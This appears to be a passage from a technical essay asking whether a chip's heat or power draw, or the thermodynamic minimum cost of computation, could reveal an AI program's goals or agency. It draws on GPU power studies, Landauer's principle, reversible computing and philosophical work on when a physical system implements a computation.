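Large training clusters run some computations only for the power they draw. When tens of thousands of GPUs train one model, they compute nearly in sync, pause to exchange results, and start again. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins et al., 2026) reports that an H100's power drops by about 80 per cent within milliseconds during such a pause. It estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 megawatts to 7 and then jump back. Gas turbines need minutes to make changes of that size. If demand changes faster than generators can follow, the grid's voltage and frequency drift out of their safe range, which can damage equipment.

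*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta dealt with this on a cluster of about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Each GPU runs a small extra program that continuously sends instructions to the chip's matrix circuits. The program generates its own numbers inside the chip, so it takes up no space in the main memory, and it can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. It also times its instructions. If they start to take too long, the training job probably needs the same circuits, so the program yields them. Ardestani and colleagues found that the program slowed training by less than 3 per cent and completely removed the pulses in the cluster's power.

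Jensen and colleagues regard such dummy work as a waste of energy. Filling a one-second pause across the 50,000 GPUs takes 28 megajoules, or almost 8 kilowatt-hours, and the next pause soon follows. They propose putting batteries and filters next to the racks. The batteries charge when the GPUs pause and discharge when they resume. In tests, a ten-kilowatt prototype turned sudden drops in the rack's power into gradual changes in grid power over tens of seconds.

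Of the two remedies, only dummy work makes the chips give off steadier heat. With batteries, the chips still heat and cool in time with the training. A power meter between the batteries and the chips can therefore still be used to distinguish training from idling, but one on the grid side can't.

Dummy work also fits badly with the idea that heat indicates self-maintenance. It helps keep the data centre safely connected to its power supply, a connection that the power swings from useful training put at risk. Dummy work, whose results nobody uses, would therefore score higher than training on a criterion based on energy spent on the data centre's own persistence.

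### Same computation with different heat, and the reverse

Heat is not a reliable guide to computation, because the same computation can give off different amounts of heat, and different computations can give off the same amount.

The A100 experiment is the best-known counterexample to the first half, although someone could object that multiplying different numbers is a different computation. The clock experiment avoids that objection. For the tasks that required written answers, Maliakel and colleagues made each model choose the most probable token every time, so a model should write the same answer at 180 megahertz as at 2,842, even though the GPU gives off over two fifths less heat at the lower speed.

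Software also affects energy use. Niu and colleagues ran the same models with several inference engines, the programs that load a model and organise its calculations. Two of the engines, TensorRT-LLM and vLLM, used 25 to 40 per cent less energy per token than a third, Transformers. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a single matrix product on a GB200, which can either multiply 32-bit numbers directly or combine products of 16-bit numbers. The direct method generally drew less power but took more than twice as long, so the 16-bit method was about 40 per cent more energy-efficient for larger matrices.

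It should even be possible to change how much heat a model produces by reordering its weights. The order of the units within a layer of a neural network is arbitrary, so moving a unit together with all its connections doesn't change the function the network computes. Gregersen and colleagues suggest sorting the weights in this way to save power. They had not yet tried it on a trained model, but their results for sorted tables make it plausible.

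For the reverse case, Jain and colleagues compared several kinds of program on the MI300X. One generated text with Llama 3, another adjusted the weights of Llama 2, and a third produced images with Stable Diffusion. The sizes of the power peaks above the chip's rated limit had very similar distributions for all of them. About 80 per cent of the peaks were no more than 1.2 times the limit, and less than 1 per cent came near the maximum of 1.7 times. The number of peaks differed, with Llama 3 with 70 billion weights having the most, so the full power records would not be identical.

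Different computations can draw similar power partly because the chip's control system raises the clock speed until the chip reaches its power limit or its top frequency. A light computation therefore runs at a higher frequency than a heavy one, and both can draw nearly the same power. Meta's dummy program adds to this similarity by drawing power when the training job does not.

A finer measurement can tell such programs apart in some cases. Attackers have long recovered secret keys from smart cards by recording tiny variations in power while the card encrypts a message. This works because power depends on the bits being processed, as in the A100 experiment, so heat does carry some information about a computation. But the attacker already knows which encryption program the card runs and uses the power record only to recover the key. An investigator who knew nothing about a program would lack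 that starting point, and a goal is harder to locate than a key because a key is a definite string of bits.

### Two models with opposite goals

A direct test would compare two models that differ as little as possible apart from their goals. Researchers could train two copies of the same network design, one to win at chess and the other to lose, then run both on the same positions on the same chip and record the chip's power draw.

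The comparison would need a number of controls:

- Both copies should process the same amount of text. A model that likes to explain its moves at length would give off more heat for that reason alone, so the researchers could feed both copies the same fixed replies instead of letting them write their own.
- The clock speed should be fixed and the chip should stay below its power limit. Otherwise a difference in bit flips might show up as a difference in time.
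- The weights of the two copies should have the same average, spread and share of zeros.
- Each goal needs several separately trained copies, and each copy needs several versions with its units in a different order. These would show how much the power varies for reasons unrelated to the goal.
- All runs should use one chip and last for minutes. Gregersen and colleagues saw shifts of up to 10 watts when their cloud provider moved them to another machine.

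The researchers would then have to predict the goal of newly trained copies from their power alone. It is hard to decide how closely the numbers in the two copies should match. If every bit flip matched, their power would match too, and the test could not tell them apart. If the numbers matched only roughly, any remaining difference in power might come from a side effect of training, such as losing positions producing more zeros inside the network. A successful prediction would show that power correlates with the goal in this kind of model, but not yet that anyone could recognise the goal in a different design.

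None of the power studies above includes such a comparison, and it is not clear that anyone has carried one out. However, a simple example suggests that power measurements could not identify goals in every case. In many chess networks, the last layer gives each possible move a score, and the program plays the move with the highest one. Suppose an engineer reverses the sign of every number in that layer. The highest score becomes the lowest, so the program now plays the move that used to score worst. Computers usually store the sign of such a number in a single bit, and reversing every sign doesn't change whether two successive numbers have the same sign. Almost exactly the same number of bits therefore flip as the numbers pass through the circuits. The adding circuits might treat negative totals slightly differently, but a power meter would probably show no difference, even though the program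 now has the opposite goal.

The original assumption needs correcting because a GPU's heat does depend on what it computes. The heat varies with bit flips and the type of workload, but no known measurement of it reveals a program's goals.

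## Calculating how much heat a computation must produce

Power measurements describe existing chips, and a different design could behave differently. The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat a computation must produce on any hardware. If that minimum depended on a program's goals, heat would in principle be evidence of agency, even if waste heat from present-day chips obscured it.

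### Landauer cost, mismatch cost and residual entropy production

A cyclist climbing a hill spends effort in three ways. Some of it goes into gaining height, and the cyclist can get that part back by rolling down again. Some goes to waste because the gear suits a different slope, and friction takes the rest. Wolpert (2019), in *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics*, divides the entropy that a computer sends to its surroundings along similar lines. For surroundings at a single temperature T, and counting in bits, the division is

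Q / (k_B T ln 2) = [S(p) − S(fp)] + [D(p‖q) − D(fp‖fq)] + R

- Q is the average heat that the device releases in one run.
- f is the rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "set the bit to 0".
- p is the probability distribution of the inputs that the device actually receives, and fp is the distribution of outputs that results.
- q is the input distribution for which this particular device produces the least entropy, and fq is the distribution of outputs that q would give.
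- S is Shannon entropy.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂[p(x)/q(x)], summed over all inputs x. It measures how far p is from q and is zero when they are the same.
- R is the residual entropy production.

The first bracket is the Landauer cost, the amount of uncertainty that disappears when inputs become outputs. It depends only on f and p, so it is the same for a silicon chip and an abacus. The second bracket is the mismatch cost, and the hardware affects it only through q. Everything else about the hardware, such as leaking current or switching speed, goes into R. Mismatch cost and R together make up the entropy production.

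The formula for mismatch cost subtracts any difference between p and q that remains in the outputs, because only the difference lost during the computation produces entropy. If every input has its own output, none of the difference is lost, so the mismatch cost is zero however much p and q differ.

The work that produces the Landauer heat can be recovered, so this heat is not waste in the same sense. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a single particle in a cylinder. The particle represents a 1 when it is in the top half and a 0 when it is in the bottom half. Pushing a piston slowly down to the middle sets the bit to 0, and the work leaves the cylinder as heat. Letting the piston rise slowly returns all the work, but makes the bit random again. Erasing a bit can therefore produce no entropy, even though it is the textbook example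 of an irreversible operation.

This simple form of the formula assumes that every computational state corresponds to the same number of physical states. It would need a correction for a memory cell with more physical states for 1 than for 0.

### Erasing a biased bit

Suppose a device erases bits that are 0 with probability 0.9, but its design suits bits that are 0 half the time. The inputs have an entropy of 0.469 bits and the output, always 0, has none. The Landauer cost is therefore 0.469 bits. For the mismatch cost,

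D(p‖q) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits

The output is 0 under both p and q, so D(fp‖fq) is zero and the mismatch cost is the full 0.531 bits. If R is zero, the total is exactly one bit for any input distribution, because more predictable inputs lower the Landauer cost and raise the mismatch cost by the same amount.

An engineer could build a second device for the biased bits. It would release only 0.469 bits of heat on average, but more than the first device if the inputs became fair.

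| Share of 0s the design suits | Actual share of 0s | Landauer cost (bits) | Mismatch cost (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 0.737 | 1.737 |

Condon and colleagues give a rule that explains these numbers. Let Q(x) be the average heat, in bits, that a device releases on input x. For each output, add up 2^(−Q(x)) over all the inputs that lead to it. The second law permits any values of Q(x) for which none of these sums exceeds 1. The first device releases one bit on either input, and ½ + ½ = 1. The second releases 0.152 bits on a 0 and 3.322 bits on a 1, which gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Both devices are at the limit, so a designer can reduce the heat released on the common input only by increasing it on the rare one.

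The same rule applies to larger operations. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the gate keeps only its output, the inputs 00, 01 and 10 all lead to 0, and only 11 leads to 1. The gate can process 11 without releasing any heat. If all four inputs are equally likely, the best design releases log₂ 3 (about 1.585) bits of heat for each of the other three, so the average over all four is 1.19 bits.

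### Why a GPU runs so far above the minimum

Bhalachandra and colleagues found that, with random entries, the A100 drew 398 watts while carrying out 18.6 trillion operations a second. That is about 21 picojoules per operation, or 43 for each multiplication paired with an addition.

Such a step takes in 192 bits and returns 64, so with random inputs it loses at most about 128 bits. Losing 128 bits at 300 kelvins must produce at least 128 times the Landauer bound, or about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat. The chip gives off more than a hundred million times as much. Constant entries carry no uncertainty, so the Landauer minimum for them is zero, but the chip still used about 25 picojoules per step.

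Even a count of 128 erased bits is arguably too high. Both tables stay in memory throughout the multiplication, so anyone who has them could recover the previous running total, apart from rounding, by subtracting the latest product from the current one. The minimum heat under Landauer's principle is therefore close to zero for the multiplication as a whole. But the arithmetic circuit overwrites its copies of the entries without access to the originals.

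Condon and colleagues illustrate this problem with three people. Eve sends copies of a random bit to Alice and Bob, who cannot communicate, and Alice has to erase hers. No information disappears overall, because Bob still has the bit, but Alice can't use his copy. She therefore has to release one bit's worth of heat, all of which is entropy production. Physicists call this a modularity cost. It arises constantly in ordinary computers because they consist of separate gates, each of which responds only to its own inputs.

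Wolpert and colleagues list two further reasons why real computers exceed the Landauer bound. Computers have to finish in a limited time, and the minimum entropy production rises as that time gets shorter. They also repeat the same physical process at every clock tick, so q stays fixed while the distribution of the machine's states changes, and q cannot match that distribution at every tick.

Using the same eraser at every clock tick can release more heat than the Landauer minimum. Suppose a bit is random at the first tick and, having been erased, is certainly 0 at the second. The Landauer minimum is one bit of heat at the first tick and zero at the second. An eraser designed for random bits releases one bit of heat at each tick, or two in total. The best single design for both ticks is one suited to bits that are 0 three quarters of the time, and it still releases 1.62 bits in total, compared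 with the minimum of one.

*Thermodynamics of computations with absolute irreversibility, unidirectional transitions, and stochastic computation times* (Manzano, Kardeş and colleagues, 2023) adds up the mismatch cost over all the ticks of a computation. The sum is a lower limit on the entropy production of any clocked digital computer, whatever its circuits do physically within a tick. To calculate a number for this limit, one still has to know or assume q.

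Parts of a cell come much closer to the minimum heat than the A100 does. Wolpert and colleagues report that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions, decode those instructions using an amount of energy within a factor of ten of the Landauer bound. A ribosome's heat is therefore fairly close to the minimum its information processing requires, whereas more than 99.999999 per cent of the A100's heat has other causes.

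### Computing without losing information

A calculator that replaces 7 and 5 with 12 loses information, because 6 and 6 would also have given 12. If it replaces only the 7 with 12 and keeps the 5, it loses no information, because subtracting 5 from 12 recovers the 7. This second step is logically reversible, so the minimum heat it must produce under Landauer's principle is zero.

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that most useful computation needs many irreversible steps, so the minimum heat would grow with the length of the computation. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this. His machine runs the program forwards, recording whatever each step would normally discard, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the program backwards, which undoes the record step by step until the memory that held it is blank again. The machine ends with the input and the answer,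 and no step merges two different states into one.

Condon and colleagues describe the extra memory and time this can take. The record can need as much memory as the program has steps, and later versions that use less memory take longer. A machine with nothing pushing it forwards would also move back and forth at random, and need about t² moves to get through t steps. A small push fixes this but uses a small amount of energy per step.

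The input is harder to clear without producing heat. Bennett's method leaves the input stored alongside the answer, and a machine that runs repeatedly must eventually clear old inputs. If only one input could have produced the answer, the machine can in principle calculate that input from the answer and use the result to clear the stored copy without producing heat. This is impractical for the one-way functions used in cryptography, which are easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse.

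The minimum heat for a task is also a poor guide to the heat a particular program must produce, because two programs can compute the same function in different ways. Condon and colleagues compare two circuits that check whether all of a set of random bits are 1. The first combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one remains, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 bits. The second combines a running result with one bit at a time, which takes 1,023 steps. Both circuits erase their inputs and intermediate results.

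The tournament produces about 500 bits of entropy and the chain slightly more than 2, by the paper's formulas. The tournament's first round leaves 512 intermediate results, each of which is 1 with probability one quarter, and erasing each one produces 0.81 bits of entropy. In the chain, the running result is almost certainly 0 after the first few steps, so erasing it produces almost no entropy.

These figures assume ideal gates that work infinitely slowly and can have any heat values the second law permits. Condon and colleagues call this a "spherical cow" assumption. They also prove that finding the best heat values exactly is intractable for circuits in general, because it requires the probability of every input at every gate. An investigator could estimate these probabilities by running the circuit on random inputs and counting how often each gate receives each input.

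### Gaining information with almost no heat

Takahashi and Hayashi prove that learning has no fixed heat output unless one also counts the heat produced by preparing blank memory. This complicates the use of thermodynamic criteria of agency, which often concern what a system knows about its surroundings.

In their Proposition 1, n bits describe the environment, and the system has an n-bit memory register that somebody else has already set to zero. The system applies XOR, which flips each memory bit whose matching environment bit is 1. If the environment is 101, the register changes from 000 to 101. Applying XOR again would change it back to 000, so the step is logically reversible. A system that performs this step slowly enough can keep the heat it produces below any positive amount.

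The register now holds a perfect copy of the environment. Their mutual information, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, has risen from zero to the environment's entropy, which is n bits if the environment's bits are fair and independent.

This works only if the register starts blank. If it had started with random, unknown digits, say 011, XOR would have turned them into 110, and nobody could have worked out anything about the environment from the result. To copy a new environment, the system must first clear the old copy. If the old environment is still there to compare with, the system can clear the copy by repeating the XOR, without having to release any heat. If the environment has changed, clearing n random bits releases at least n k_B T ln 2 of heat.

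Takahashi and Hayashi close the accounting boundary by including the preparation of the memory. For a learner in contact with surroundings at one temperature, and under some assumptions about how the learner and its data change, they obtain

Q_diss ≥ k_B T ln 2 × ΔI − T ΔS_sys

Q_diss is again the heat released, ΔI is the information gained in bits, and ΔS_sys is the change in the learner's entropy. In the XOR example, the register's entropy rises by n bits as it fills up, and the two terms on the right cancel. If the learner reuses its memory and ends each cycle with the same entropy it started with, ΔS_sys is zero, and the learner must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat for every bit it gains.

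Closing the boundary therefore restores a link between learning and heat, but the link is weak in practice. The minimum energy needed to blank a gigabyte of memory is about 23 picojoules, roughly half of what the A100 used for one multiplication and addition. The bound also allows a system to produce a lot of heat without learning anything.

The bound also doesn't depend on what the information is about. The minimum heat per bit is the same for a robot that records the position of its charging dock and one that records where raindrops hit a window, though only the first record helps a robot keep running. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's criterion depends on this difference, so an investigator can't apply it by measuring heat, even with the boundary closed.

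### Which facts about a program affect its heat

The Landauer cost of a computation depends on which inputs produce the same output and how often each input occurs. Its entropy production also depends on the intermediate steps and the hardware. None of the formulas includes the purpose of the outputs.

Sorting a shuffled pack of 52 cards, for example, removes log₂(52!), or about 226 bits, of uncertainty. Condon and colleagues prove that a suitable circuit could sort without producing any entropy if every starting order is equally likely. The 226 bits are the same for ascending and descending order, and don't depend on why the dealer is sorting the pack.

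Abeywardena and Draper (2026), in *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing*, calculated mismatch costs for a decoder, a program that restores missing symbols in a transmission by checking the remaining ones against one another. Although the code had only seven symbols, the main program could reach about 4.2 million states. On hardware that handles all states equally well, one run irreversibly loses at least about 0.5 attojoules (5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) at 300 kelvins. This estimate excludes losses from memory and equals the Landauer bound for erasing about 180 bits.

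The same program had a different minimum heat output on different hardware. When Abeywardena and Draper assumed hardware that favoured some states over others, the most heat the main program had to produce rose from 0.22 to 0.31 attojoules, although the decoding steps stayed the same.

The heat that decoding must produce also depended on the kind of damage to the transmission. When the decoder could repair the damage, the required heat fell from about 0.215 to 0.186 attojoules as missing symbols became more common. When it could not, the required heat hardly changed. The difference arises because repair merges states. When the decoder fills in a missing symbol, transmissions with different gaps become the same complete message. A program that merged states in the same pattern but produced nonsense would require the same heat on the same hardware, so the difference is not a thermodynamic sign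 of success at a task.

Suppose a thermostat receives one of 256 equally likely temperature readings, turns the heater on for the lower half and off for the upper half, and then discards the reading. It reduces eight bits to one, so its Landauer cost is seven bits. A thermostat wired backwards, which heats the room when it is already warm, has the same Landauer cost, because swapping "on" and "off" does not change which readings share an output. Goals can still affect heat indirectly, by changing the inputs.

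After an hour, the working thermostat might receive only four readings, all close to the target and equally common. The minimum heat it must produce would then fall to the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. The crossed thermostat might receive the same extreme reading every time, so its minimum would fall to zero. An ideal heat meter could detect this difference. However, a thermometer in each room could show which thermostat was keeping its room comfortable, and the heat meter could not, because a sensor stuck at one value would also bring the minimum to zero.

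## Choosing the computational states

To calculate the minimum heat a thermostat must dissipate under Landauer's principle, an investigator first has to decide what counts as a reading and an output. This is easy for a thermostat but harder for a language-model agent, which consists of a language model and a program that runs it in a loop, carries out the actions it writes (such as searching the web or editing a file) and adds the results to its text. The agent's states could be the stored weights, the numbers the model computes as it runs, the text so far, or the whole record of text, files and tools. An investigator who restates a criterion of agency in terms of computational states has to choose among these and defend the choice.

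### Finding a program in a rock

If any choice of states were acceptable, anyone could find any program in any object. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, which is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) analyzes the argument step by step. Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and the object is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Putnam groups the rock's physical states from the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as A, and those from the other three minutes as B. The rock therefore goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does. With more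 groups, it could go through the states of a chess program in the middle of a game, and a criterion based only on the sequence of states would have to treat the rock and the chess program alike.

Chalmers replies that a real implementation must also be able to make the right transitions in situations that did not occur. A pocket calculator that shows 12 after 7 + 5 would have shown 13 after 7 + 6. Putnam's groups contain only the states the rock passed through in one seven-minute period. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither group. Chess positions that never came up in the game correspond to nothing in the rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives a simpler example, a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T + 1, T + 2 and T + 3. Labeling these temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1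 makes the rock appear to alternate between two states, but T does not reliably lead to T + 1, because a rock at temperature T cools in the evening.

Chalmers then shows that surprisingly simple objects can meet this demand. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which steps through its states regardless of outside conditions, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial position provides a new sequence of clock states, which can represent the automaton states that the actual run never reached. Every transition is then reliable, so the rock implements every automaton that takes no input.

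Inputs make it harder to group a device's physical states into the computational states of a chosen program, because the next state must depend on the input as well as the current state. But if the device keeps a complete list of its inputs, each input sequence leaves it in a different physical state, so the investigator can again assign the groups freely. In Chalmers's example, a device that answers 0 to everything, if given an input list and a dial, also implements a program that checks whether each number is prime and then answers 0 either way.

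The text so far is an input list of this kind, so language models have the same problem. If an investigator treats each possible text as a single state without parts, a chatbot that logs its conversations and always answers "OK" could count as running a program that works out an elaborate plan before answering "OK". To rule this out, Chalmers requires each state to have several parts. Each part must have its own region of the machine, be able to vary independently, and affect the others as the program's variables affect one another. In a false implementation, every part would have to carry a copy of all the others. With three parts, the system would triple in size at every step and become about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in 100 steps. Chalmers concedes that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because an operating system can move a variable to any free memory.

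Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to transitions that never happen. He defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton on one particular run. He is arguing against the idea that computation produces conscious experience, and it does seem odd that a transition that never happens could affect what someone feels now. The objection has less force against a criterion of agency. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test, for example, already depends on how scrambling a system's information would affect its survival.

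### Whether a computation needs a user

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, add a different condition, that a physical system computes only when something uses it to find the result of an abstract calculation. A student who wants to add 7 and 5 encodes the numbers by pressing keys, the calculator's circuits change state, and the student decodes the display. In their view, a physical system that changes state without this encoding and decoding is not computing. They call whatever does the encoding and decoding the "computational entity". It need not be human or conscious, and they allow that it could be an AI.

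An onlooker could check whether such an entity is present, so the condition is objective, but it does not concern the device alone. Similarly, whether a man is an uncle is an objective fact that depends on other people. Horsman and colleagues hold that Egyptian hieroglyphs did not communicate during the centuries when nobody could read them, although they had the potential to. By the same reasoning, an AI agent whose users had all left for good would no longer be computing, even if every voltage in the machine stayed the same. A bacterium remains an agent whether or not anyone is studying it, so this dependence on users is awkward for a criterion of agency that is meant to be intrinsic.

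A theorist could reply that the agent is its own computational entity. An agent that sends a sum to a calculator program and reads the answer does make that program compute, but this doesn't explain what makes the agent's own states computational. It seems better to drop the claim that the machine computes and to treat the program's states as a description that is worth using if it predicts well, whether or not anyone uses the machine. Meteorologists treat a hurricane's wind speed the same way.

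### Three kinds of closure

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) offers tests that do not require a user. When a computer carries out the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, but not on what each electron is doing. Rosas and colleagues call a level of description software-like if it is self-contained in this way. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) likewise treats being self-contained, or closure, as the condition for a level to be well defined.

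A lamp that shows red or green and stores the colour it will show next has four states, one for each combination of current and next colour. At each step, the lamp switches to the stored colour and then randomly picks a new one to store, which has a 90% chance of matching the colour now showing. An investigator could group the four states into pairs by the stored colour, which is a good grouping, or by the colour showing, which is a bad one.

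A grouping has informational closure if the history of the groups predicts their future as well as the detailed history does. With X for the detailed states and Z for the groups, the condition is

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where I is mutual information. If the investigator groups by stored colour, the next stored colour will match the current one with probability 0.9, and knowing the colour on show does not improve this forecast. Both sides equal 0.531 bits, so the condition holds. If the investigator groups by the colour on show, someone who sees only the lamp can again predict the next colour with 90 per cent accuracy, which is worth 0.531 bits. Someone who can read the memory knows the next colour for certain, which is worth one bit. The condition fails by 0.469 bits.

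To test for causal closure, the investigator sorts the detailed histories into classes, putting two together if they give the same probabilities for the future of the groups, and then sorts the histories of the groups in the same way. The grouping is causally closed if the two sortings match. Anyone can then change the future of the groups by acting on the groups, without knowing the details. Grouping by the stored colour is causally closed because both sortings depend only on the latest stored colour. Grouping by the colour on show is not, because the detailed sorting depends on the stored colour, while the sorting of group histories depends on the colour on show. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal and informational closure always occur together. They caution that the result supports claims about interventions only if the detailed description omits nothing relevant.

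To test for computational closure, the investigator puts detailed histories in the same class if they lead to the same predictions about the detailed future. These classes are the states of the simplest machine that could produce the behaviour. A grouping is computationally closed if merging states of this machine gives the simplest machine for the groups. The lamp's simplest machine has one state for each stored colour, because the colour on show has no effect on what follows. Grouping by stored colour gives the same machine, so that grouping is closed. Grouping by the colour on show is not closed, because it requires one state for each colour on show, and merging the stored-colour states cannot produce those states.

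If a fair coin toss decided each new colour, the lamp would be a counterexample that Rosas and colleagues use. The displayed colours would then look like coin tosses, and the simplest machine for them has one state. Merging the lamp's two states also gives one state, so the bad grouping has computational closure even though the memory still reveals the next colour.

| Grouping | New colour matches | Prediction from groups (bits) | Prediction from details (bits) | Informational and causal closure | Computational closure |
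|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored colour | 90% | 0.531 | 0.531 | Yes | Yes |
| Colour on show | 90% | 0.531 | 1 | No | No |
| Colour on show | 50% | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |

Closure depends on the whole history of the groups. In another example from Rosas and colleagues, a machine cycles through a, b, c and d, and the investigator groups a and b as A, and c and d as B, which gives the repeating pattern A, A, B, B. One letter is not enough to predict the next, but the last two always are, so the grouping is informationally closed. Similarly, a whole conversation may predict what comes next much better than its last word does.

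Informational closure does not by itself rule out Putnam's rock. A and B always alternate during those seven minutes, so no further detail could improve the forecast. The test has to cover many runs with different starting states and surroundings. The time of day would then improve the forecast for the rock in the sun, so closure would fail. Anderson and Piccinini proposed a stricter condition in 2024, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which requires every physical state in a group to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the group does. The warming rock fails this condition even on a single morning, because we can tell from a temperature of T + 2 that it has reached its second 0.

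Many groupings of the same machine's states can be closed, including useless ones. A value that never changes qualifies because its future can be predicted perfectly from its present. Pure noise also qualifies if no further detail helps to predict it, although Rosas and colleagues class it as computationally trivial because the simplest machine that describes it has only one state.

### Comparing the candidates

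The weights normally stay fixed while an agent is running. They are closed, but a state that never changes cannot record anything the agent has seen or done. It makes more sense to treat the weights as the rule that takes the agent from one state to the next. They would become states themselves if training continued while the agent was in use.

Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. The chip overwrites most of them almost immediately, but it caches some intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token. Anyone with the weights and the text can recompute the cache, apart from rounding differences, so a scheduler can move an agent to other chips by sending only the text. The cache therefore adds almost nothing to a forecast based on the text. It is still a better choice of state than the text for explaining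 how the model arrives at its next token, because it has the interacting parts that Chalmers requires.

The text predicts well as long as it includes everything the agent uses. Suppose a shopping agent keeps its remaining budget in a file. Two copies of the agent have the same text, but one file contains a budget of 5 euros and the other 500. When they open their files, the copy with 5 euros stops and the copy with 500 orders a bicycle. The text therefore fails the closure test, as the displayed colour did.

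Adding the files to the state solves this problem, but it is hard to know where to stop. The price of the bicycle is on a shop's website, which depends on the shop's staff, so an investigator who kept adding whatever improved the forecast would end up counting the whole shop as part of the agent. It is more sensible to treat the price as an input and require only that the record and the inputs together predict what the agent does next. The same boundary problem exists at the physical level, but it is milder here because an engineer can list the files and tools the program may use.

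The same record also exists at several levels. Ellis and Drossel (2019), in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, list seven logical levels in an ordinary computer, from the application program down to binary logic. The shopping agent's budget is a number at one level and a pattern of bits at another. Ellis and Drossel argue that engineers move between levels by "black boxing" rather than coarse-graining. Engineers describe a component by what it does and leave out its internal workings, so different circuits can count as the same adder.

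A fixed list of voltages for each of the agent's states would not be enough, because the budget might occupy one memory address now and another later. The investigator has to follow the program's own addressing to find it. The investigator must also specify when to read the state, because a GPU carries out billions of operations between one token and the next, and a snapshot taken halfway through does not correspond to any finished text.

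### Text with and without the random seed

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler then picks one with the help of a random number. The number usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed rule that starts from a number known as the seed and turns each number into the next. In symbols,

next token = g(text, r) and next r = h(r)

where r is the generator's current state, g stands for the model and sampler together, and h is the generator's rule. If r is part of the state, the program is deterministic. If it is not, the program is a Markov chain, a process in which the current state fixes only the probabilities of the next one. The chain moves from a text to the same text plus token w with probability p(w | text).

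Suppose a customer-service agent has to decide whether to give a refund, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no". Someone who has only the text has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the answer, while someone who also has r and the weights can work it out before the agent gives it. As with the lamp, the memory already holds what will decide the next step, so the text is not strictly informationally closed.

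Including r restores closure but removes the probabilities, so a criterion can no longer calculate anything from them. The state then also contains a component that runs through the same sequence whatever the conversation is about, like the clock in Chalmers's rock. Leaving r out means treating the generator as part of the surroundings, as a physicist treats the air molecules that jostle a speck of dust. A good argument for leaving it out is that an engineer could replace the generator with another good one, or with a chip that takes random numbers from electrical noise, and the agent would still make each choice with the same frequency. But a researcher who fixes the seed to replay a run has good reason to include r.

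Even with the same seed, a real system may not produce the same text twice. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on how many requests are in the batch, and the resulting difference in rounding can change which token is selected when the choice is close. Knowing about another user's request would then help to predict this agent's text, although hardly anyone would count that request among the agent's states.

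### How the choice affects later calculations

For the refund decision, the candidates give different answers to two questions that matter for any calculation of entropy or reversibility.

| States | Uncertainty about the next state | Can an earlier state return? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None | The state never changes |
| Cache | 0.469 bits | Only after someone clears the cache |
| Text | 0.469 bits | No, because the text only grows |
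| Text and generator state | None | No |
| Whole record | 0.469 bits, plus any uncertainty about replies from tools | Files can return to earlier contents, but a complete log cannot |

Whether a process can return to earlier states matters most for criteria that compare the process with its reverse. If the text only grows, no transition runs backwards. A program that adds random letters to a page would look just as irreversible as an agent carrying out a plan. Experiments on detailed balance therefore need states that an agent can revisit.

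The choice also affects estimates of heat. For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up about 330 kilobytes per token, or 2.6 billion bits for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. The text needs only 17 bits per token, or 17,000 bits. Because the text determines the cache, the cache has no more entropy than the text, and the minimum heat for erasing it is no higher. An investigator who instead multiplied the size of the cache by the Landauer bound would estimate a minimum of about 7.5 × 10⁻¹² joules, roughly 150,000 times the figure for the text.

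Whether an agent survives also depends on which states are chosen to identify it. If a company replaces the model but keeps the files, an agent identified by its weights ends, while one identified by the record in those files continues. If someone deletes the files and starts again with the same model, only the agent identified by its weights survives. A viability function would therefore have to measure different things depending on how the agent is identified.

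### A procedure for choosing states

Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, and no investigator could tabulate every possible text of 1,000 tokens. However, programs are easier to test than bacteria in one respect, because an engineer can copy a program exactly, change one thing and run both copies. An investigator could proceed as follows:

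1. State what the criterion is about (for example, the next action or survival over a month), and choose a time step to match.
2. Separate the inputs from the states, and say which detailed description will serve as the standard for testing closure.
3. Write down how memory contents correspond to states before looking at any run. Then check the correspondence on new starting states and new inputs, which Putnam's rock would fail.
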